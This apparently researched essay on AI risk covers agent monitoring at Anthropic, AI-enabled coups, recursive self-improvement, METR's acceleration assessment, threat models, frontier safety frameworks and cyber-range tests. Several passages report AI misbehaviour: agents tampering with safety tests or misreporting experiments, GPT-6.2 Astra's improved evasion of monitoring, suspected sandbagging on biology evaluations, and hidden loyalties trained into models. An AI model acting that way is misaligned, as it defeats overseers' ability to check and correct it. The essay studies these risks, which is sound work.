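People can correct an agent only if they notice what it is doing, and Anthropic's operations show how hard this has become. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent can take it. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

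So people see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. The monitoring may still work, since most of the rest may be harmless, but human control depends on automated systems choosing the right 50. If one in a million of those billion decisions were dangerous and the monitor missed only 1% of the dangerous ones, ten would get through each month. If the monitors were AI models similar to the agents, they might also share the agents' blind spots.

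Companies face commercial pressure to check AI's work less. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work as its AI model Claude produces more code. A company in this position can let finished work wait for a reviewer or review less of it, and competitors that review less will move faster.

Optimists can point out that checking work is often much easier than doing it. A person who could never find a mathematical proof can use a program to verify it line by line, and AI can help people review the work of other AIs. This argument is strong for tasks with a clear test of success, but weaker for decisions such as how to train a new model, where a subtle mistake might not show for months.

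### Doing without other people's cooperation

AI that does exactly what its controllers want could be dangerous too, depending on who they are.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry weapons, run ministries and pass on orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. The elite unit assigned to lead the assault refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

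A coup today requires the help of many people, who can refuse to give it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. It assumes that AI will surpass top human experts at work that matters for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Governments and armies would then have reason to give this work to AI, which would do it better and more cheaply. Those who control the AI would no longer need the consent of the people who used to do the work, so a small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy.

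People could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could order military and government AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally inside an army or ministry until the day of the coup. If that model also helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan and hack better than everyone else. Unlike criminals, these people would not have to get around a model's safeguards, because they decide what the safeguards are.

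The argument that AI could help someone seize power is weakest on physical force. Armies still consist mostly of people, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd even if their general uses AI. A plotter's opponents, including courts, rival parties, other companies and other states, would also have AI. A government that saw the danger could keep humans in the important positions.

Someone plotting a coup needs to replace with AI only the people whose refusal would stop him. AI that watches a population and identifies organisers would let a small loyal force do the work of a large one, long before robots replace soldiers. Opponents' AI protects them only if it is about as good as the plotter's. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it was using internally but had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its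 own development?*. An AI company's leaders can therefore already have better AI than the rest of the world for a time. This lead is probably far too small to make a coup possible today, but it would matter more if AI progress became much faster.

Making AI more obedient, the usual remedy for loss of control, lowers the risk that it escapes its controllers but makes it a better tool for a coup, unless developers also train it to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues want rules against AI assistance with coups and audits for hidden loyalties, and they want more than a few people to have access to powerful systems. A plotter who replaced people with AI would also put himself at risk, because he would remove those who might have noticed that the AI was pursuing a different goal from his.

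### AI that improves AI

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and research may need things that AI can't supply.

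A simple model makes the condition precise. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that when $A$ doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour. Then the speed of improvement is

$$A' = A^p L^q$$

where $p$ describes how past progress affects further progress, and $q$ how much extra labour helps. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $A^{p-1}L^q$. As long as people do all the research, $L$ rises only when companies hire. If AI does the research, $L$ grows with $A$. Setting $L = A$ gives

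$$\frac{A'}{A} = A^{p+q-1}$$

The growth rate therefore rises only if $p + q$ is above 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, AI continues to improve but the growth rate falls.

The table compares three values of $p+q$. In each case, $A$ starts at a growth rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| Time for $A$ to become | $p+q=0.9$ | $p+q=1$ | $p+q=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
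| 10 times as large | 3.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 1,000 times as large | 14 years | 10 years | 7.2 years |
| 1,000,000 times as large | 43 years | 20 years | 10.8 years |

With a sum of 1.1, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 14 years. This is impossible, so some limit would have to change the exponents before then. The first row matters more for anyone watching AI research now, because the three cases differ by only months at first and early data would hardly reveal which is real. The first row also shows that a sum of 0.9 isn't necessarily reassuring, since AI can still improve tenfold in under four years even if the feedback eventually fades.

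Fast progress in AI is different from self-amplifying progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for self-amplification as a reproduction number, like the number of people one patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 their effects weaken. Higher research productivity can speed up progress without moving this number across 1. In an extended model with several organisations, sharing improvements can push the whole field above 1 even if no single organisation is above it.

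### Scarce computing power and other limits

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI supplies a million new researchers but no new chips, most of those researchers will have to wait to run their experiments.

In the model, this lowers $q$. Suppose $p$ is 0.3 and research effort, which combines labour and experimental computing power, has an exponent of 0.8. If both grow with $A$, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If only labour grows, and it contributes half of research effort, $q$ is 0.4 and the sum is 0.7. These numbers are invented, and the real reduction could be larger. If nothing can substitute for experiments, $q$ approaches zero as the queue for chips gets longer.

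Better AI could relax this limit by choosing more informative experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power some experiments need. AI companies can also spend their growing revenue on chips, which adds another, slower feedback loop. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a new algorithm might be of little use until a larger computer is available. One attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in experiments was inconclusive. Limited computing power is the strongest objection to runaway progress, but nobody knows how much it would slow research.

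If AI is better at some research tasks than others, progress could speed up temporarily. For example, if training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Some parts of the work also have limited room for improvement. Software that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its performance.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms and at other tasks with easily checked answers, without getting much better at messier work. For the threats in the earlier sections, this would mean that AI's hacking ability accelerates before its ability to run a political campaign or a laboratory.

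### What the companies measure

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so most of the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI's role in this work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

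The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to speed. If AI made a quarter of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. Anthropic estimated speed separately in a public report of August 2026, which said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

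In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes, which suggests that the intern is very unreliable. Both descriptions could be accurate. An agent that sometimes completes several days' work can be valuable if a person can quickly tell when it has failed, but it can't yet run a research programme alone.

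### METR's outside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to an independent check. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw information about training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

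On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for more kinds of error, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that figure. If that figure is right, Anthropic's progress without this extra help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

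Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could also explain part of the apparent acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI progress, apparently because of these models. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period begins almost a year before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, so it includes months of slower progress that make later progress look faster. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers easily verified tasks.

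The public can't examine much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* criticizes Anthropic for redacting the analysis of bottlenecks. Without it, readers can't tell how hard METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck.

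They also cannot reproduce the result from released models. Mowshowitz says that these models alone could instead suggest that ability jumped once, with the Claude Mythos generation, and otherwise kept improving at the old pace. That explanation no longer fits the data when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

The assessment is stronger evidence than a company's own statement because outsiders chose how to analyse the data. But Anthropic still supplied the data, and every data series that tracks AI's contribution inside a company relies on that company's own records. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

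METR has also run a test that does not need company data, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about \$2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to \$10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test is narrow, but it suggests that agents can be very useful assistants in AI research and still add little when they work alone on a difficult, mature problem.

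### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Doubling the pace of research does not prove that progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether it has, using measurable quantities. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that tripling effort eventually triples efficiency. On their estimates, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress therefore sustains itself if a seven-point gain in AI ability is enough to triple research effort, which is about 15% more effort for each point.

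The available evidence suggests a weaker effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity, but Anthropic staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true effect was probably further below the threshold.

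However, this is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. By October, according to the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, this doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5.

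There are good reasons to doubt the figure, which comes partly from informal polls on Slack. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. And doubling each person's productivity does not double research effort if everyone still needs the same chips for experiments.

Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came after their calculation, makes acceleration more plausible but does not measure the missing number. AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it is still unknown whether each gain now produces a larger one. The fastest way to find out would be for companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people,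 experiments and AI.

### Weapons with no precedent

Faster AI research would leave less time to prepare for each threat. Models that can help with a given attack would arrive sooner, while passing laws, repairing old software and building vaccine factories would take about as long as before. If AI could also speed up science and engineering, it might produce weapons that nobody has planned for.

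Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked United States senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1%. His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, a colleague at the policy research organisation RAND. One of their five problems is that AGI might give whoever has it first "a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) quotes Mitre. The other four are shifts in power between countries, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability as states race one another.

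William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and expect the results to include new weapons of mass destruction. In the case of nuclear weapons, less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, and at ten times the speed governments would have had eight months to respond.

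The same history provides the best objection. Physicists understood the principle of the bomb early, and most of the Manhattan Project's money and workers went into the factories that produced its fissile material. Unlimited intelligence would not have built those factories overnight. A new weapon also needs testing, and a state would need many working copies to gain a decisive advantage.

This objection is strong for weapons that require heavy industry, but it hardly applies to software and only partly to biological agents, which reproduce themselves. A state or company with a sudden lead in AI might therefore gain an unprecedented ability to break into computers well before it gained any new kind of bomb. Beyond software and biology, the argument for expecting unprecedented weapons relies on science having produced surprises before. Evaluators can't write a test for a weapon that nobody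 has imagined, so the speed of AI research is one of the few warning signs they can watch.

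## Threat models and the danger thresholds built on them

A threat model specifies who might use AI to cause a particular harm, what stops them today and what an AI model would have to do for them. Without these details, the claim that AI could help criminals attack hospitals is too vague to test. AI companies use threat models to decide which abilities to test for, and how much of an ability should lead them to strengthen their safeguards.

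### From a worry to a test

A threat model starts with an actor and a harm. Suppose a small gang wants to lock a regional hospital's files and demand a ransom. It has some money and plenty of time, but none of its members has broken into a well-run network.

The gang has to get hold of an employee's password, move from that employee's account to the central servers, destroy the backups, lock the files and collect the ransom without getting caught. Records of past attacks help analysts see which steps hold such gangs back. Criminals can already buy stolen passwords and ransomware, so neither is a bottleneck. Moving from one account to the backups takes experience, which this gang lacks, and laundering a large ransom takes accomplices, which it may also lack.

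An AI agent could plausibly reach the backups for the gang, but it would be less help in supplying accomplices. The worry can now be stated as a claim that could turn out to be false: if an agent can get from an ordinary account to the backups of a network like the hospital's without expert help, gangs like this one will succeed where they now fail. Evaluators can let the agent try this on a simulated network. They should settle beforehand how many successes would change their decision, because a worrying result is easy to explain away afterwards.

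Such a test checks only part of the claim. The gang may fail to launder the money even if the agent succeeds, and an agent that fails the test might have succeeded with better tools or a more skilled user.

A threat model can involve an AI that causes harm by itself, without a criminal using it. Mowshowitz quotes an example from the GPT-6.2 system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. An AI agent doing research could alter the code or results of a safety test, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. This might look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but if it got past automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures on later models.

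Checking is the bottleneck here, so the natural test is to plant tampered work and count how often the checks catch it. OpenAI's tests for its self-improvement threshold instead measure skills such as finding out why an experiment failed or training a small model faster. They show how useful the model is as a researcher, and so how much work people are likely to give it. OpenAI separately tests how well its models can evade its monitoring, and in some of those tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evasion than GPT-6 Astra.

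### Putting numbers on a threat model

Analysts can also estimate how much damage AI would add. The simplest version multiplies four quantities:

$$\text{expected damage per year} = N \times f \times s \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that attack, $f$ the attempts each makes in a year, $s$ the share of attempts that succeed and $D$ the damage from each success.

Suppose that 200 groups make five attempts each a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does \$1 million of damage. That gives 20 successes and \$20 million of damage a year. Now suppose that AI triples the number of groups, lets each make four times as many attempts, and doubles the success rate. The 600 groups make 12,000 attempts a year, 480 succeed, and the damage is \$480 million. Together the three changes multiply the damage by 24, though none is larger than fourfold.

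Writing out the sum makes its assumptions easier to challenge. For instance, the 400 new groups are probably less skilled than the original 200. If the new groups succeed only 1% of the time and the original ones 4%, the total falls to \$240 million. The formula also assumes that defences stay the same, but victims who lose 24 times as much money would presumably spend more on protection.

The multipliers are uncertain too. If AI might multiply the number of groups by anything from one to five, attempts by two to eight and the success rate by one to four, the damage could be anywhere between \$40 million and \$3.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely because all three multipliers would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Analysts therefore often use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity from its plausible range, multiplies the values,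 and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a range of possible damage and the probability of each part of that range.

The average yearly death toll is a poor summary of the risk from a rare catastrophe. If an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, yet in almost every year nobody dies. Because such an attack is so rare, no record could show that its yearly chance was really 1 in 10,000, whereas insurance claims and police records can correct a bad model of ransomware.

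### Two published models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, built the nine cyber risk models described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Each model breaks an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and includes estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do.

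The researchers asked how these estimates would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Cybersecurity experts gave estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. Language models acting as experts gave further estimates, and the researchers combined them in a Monte Carlo simulation. AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, although the main source of the increase varied by type of attack.

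The link between a benchmark score and a real attacker's chance of success is the weakest part of this work. Nobody has observed it directly, so the threat models depend on informed guesses. When a language model supplies those guesses, they are hardly independent evidence about what language models can do. Still, a critic can change any guess he disagrees with and see how much the result changes, which is a big improvement on arguing about whether AI is "dangerous".

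In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind derived seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat-intelligence staff. They looked for the stages that required the most time, money or expertise from attackers. They then wrote 50 test challenges covering the different stages of an attack.

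They found that existing tests neglected some important stages of an attack, such as staying hidden in a network and keeping access to it over a long period. They also concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is now out of date, but their method is still useful because the steps that take attackers a lot of resources are worth testing with each new model.

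### The developers' thresholds

A danger threshold ties a developer's commitment to a threat model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write that, ideally, if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level too. If the developer can't achieve that, it should pause. In the hospital case, the rule might be that once an agent reaches the backups in three of ten attempts, the safeguards must block 99% of efforts to use it that way.

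Real thresholds are much less exact. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as enough to create unprecedented ones. Models at High need adequate safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development because they could do damage before customers have access.

The definitions below paraphrase OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in September 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

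| Developer and threshold | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: High | Give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment |
| OpenAI, cyber: High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
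| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement: High | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement: Critical | Fully automate AI research, or cause a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
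| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
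| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantially accelerate AI progress, or at a higher level automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |

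OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds describe roughly the same attacker, a person with some technical education but no expertise in weapons. OpenAI also specifies that it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were current tools, each developer could say that its new model adds little to the models already on sale, and the danger could grow substantially without any model crossing a threshold.

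### Whether OpenAI still tracks persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had thresholds for persuasion. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion as a category in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

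OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and it says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria. Instead, it sets rules for how its models should behave, limits the use of its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. Propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it, which supports leaving it out. But a country can't easily rerun an election, so some of the harm may be as irreversible as the harm from a cyberattack. Mowshowitz accepts that much of the response to persuasion has to come from society, but argues that OpenAI should still measure what its models can do.

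OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which has headings for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The document explains how OpenAI's practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore covers manipulation for its regulators but has no High or Critical level for it, whereas Google DeepMind has a threshold.

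### Current designations

OpenAI's ratings have risen quickly.

| Model and release | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

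EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms the November ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released publicly. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security professionals, as Critical. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

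A model with a high rating can still be sold. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, points out that OpenAI limited its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams, then two weeks later began selling models with comparable abilities to anyone. This comparison leaves out the safeguards. OpenAI gives the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a small group that it approves separately, and everyone else gets a model that could do the dangerous work but should refuse. How much a Critical rating should worry the public therefore depends heavily on how reliably the model refuses.

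### What "cannot rule out" means

Some designations are precautionary. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the model fell short of its threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that the model crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is similarly cautious in describing OpenAI as "treating" the models as High.

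This kind of reasoning makes sense for deciding on safeguards. If failing to safeguard a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But an outsider can infer fairly little from the designation about what the model can do.

In an invented example, ten of 100 models are dangerous. The developer gives them all an easy test and clears any model that does badly. All ten dangerous models do well, but so do 45 of the 90 harmless ones, so the developer "cannot rule out" danger in 55 models. Only ten of those, or 18%, are dangerous. On a harder test, eight of the dangerous models pass and only 5% of the harmless ones do, so 64% of the models that pass are dangerous. Two models can therefore get the same label on very different evidence.

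Dangerous abilities get harder to rule out as models improve. A multiple-choice virology exam can show that a weak model knows too little to help anyone cause harm, but once every new model gets nearly full marks, the exam can't rule out that risk for any of them. Developers then have to run slow, expensive studies with people or accept that they don't know whether a model is dangerous.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, based on expert assessments and preliminary tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model did meet the Critical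 threshold. By then, experts had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turn them into working attacks.

These results are much better evidence than a failure to rule something out. But the threshold refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the announcement describes expert tests on two. OpenAI may have had more evidence, and it would be reckless to wait until a model had broken into every such system. Still, the company used its own judgment in going from those results to "Critical".

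A model can also be wrongly rated below a threshold, because that rating assumes the model did its best in the tests. OpenAI's high-level biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. This is a guess, and differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. He thinks the case for rating the model Critical in biology is weak, but he can't dismiss it.

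### Companies that mark their own tests

The developers write the thresholds, choose the tests and decide what the results mean, and they lose money if a model fails. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Their tests provide a check on the measurements, but OpenAI assigned the ratings.

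Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The totals deserve some scepticism because SaferAI designed the standard itself and assessed only written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

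Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so the frameworks mostly cover threats that people have already identified.

OpenAI's rule for safeguards has the same weakness. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework generally doesn't say how sure the company must be that they work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% would not all succeed. But without a required figure, nobody outside the company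 can tell whether the combined protection meets the standard.

Companies can also change the thresholds. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to revise the document, since much of it dates from 2023, but a company that rewrites its limits just as its products reach them should publish and justify each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

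The frameworks are also hard to compare. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, the area where OpenAI now gives its highest rating. Several companies judge their risk relative to what competitors have released, so one careless release could loosen the limits for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could lower standards across the industry.

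In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. This may well be true, but the same argument applies to almost any costly promise a company makes alone, and the pledge was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive. CB-1 and CB-2 still determine which risks Anthropic must address, but outsiders now have less assurance that it would stop if it could not address them.

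Laws could make such promises harder to abandon. California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is trivial for these companies, and the risk of being fined for breaking a promise also gives them a reason to promise less.

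## Tests of hacking ability in simulated networks and real software

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than any other dangerous ability. They can build an isolated network from software that companies use, let an AI agent attack it, and have a program check whether the agent got in. By December 2026, two models had passed the British government's hardest test of this kind. How worrying that is depends on how the simulated network differs from real ones.

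### From puzzles to whole networks

Capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from hacking competitions, are the simplest tests. The player has to get past the protection on a small program or file to recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, includes expert-level puzzles in its tests. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

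An intrusion takes many skills, and a puzzle tests only one of them. An intruder studies the target from outside and finds a way onto one machine. That machine is rarely the one he wants, so he has to learn how the network is laid out, get accounts with wider permissions, and move from machine to machine until he reaches the data or controls he came for. He also has to avoid being noticed, sometimes for weeks.

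A cyber range lets an agent attempt all or part of this on a simulated network. Evaluators give the agent a starting point and a goal, then score its attempt. They can divide the attack into steps and count how many the agent completes. This shows progress long before any model can finish the attack, but the designers have to plan the route in advance. Or they can score only success or failure, by asking for something the agent could get only by reaching the goal. This lets the agent take any route, but a model that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that made little progress.

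### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" uses the first method. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

It completed 22 steps on average. Since three runs completed all 32, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. The steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step can stop an agent for good, so the failed runs weren't necessarily just over halfway to success.

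A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten runs are too few to rank models precisely. If two models each had a 50% chance of finishing any given run, their totals over ten runs would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The first success is more informative than these totals because it shows that a model can carry out every step in one continuous attack.

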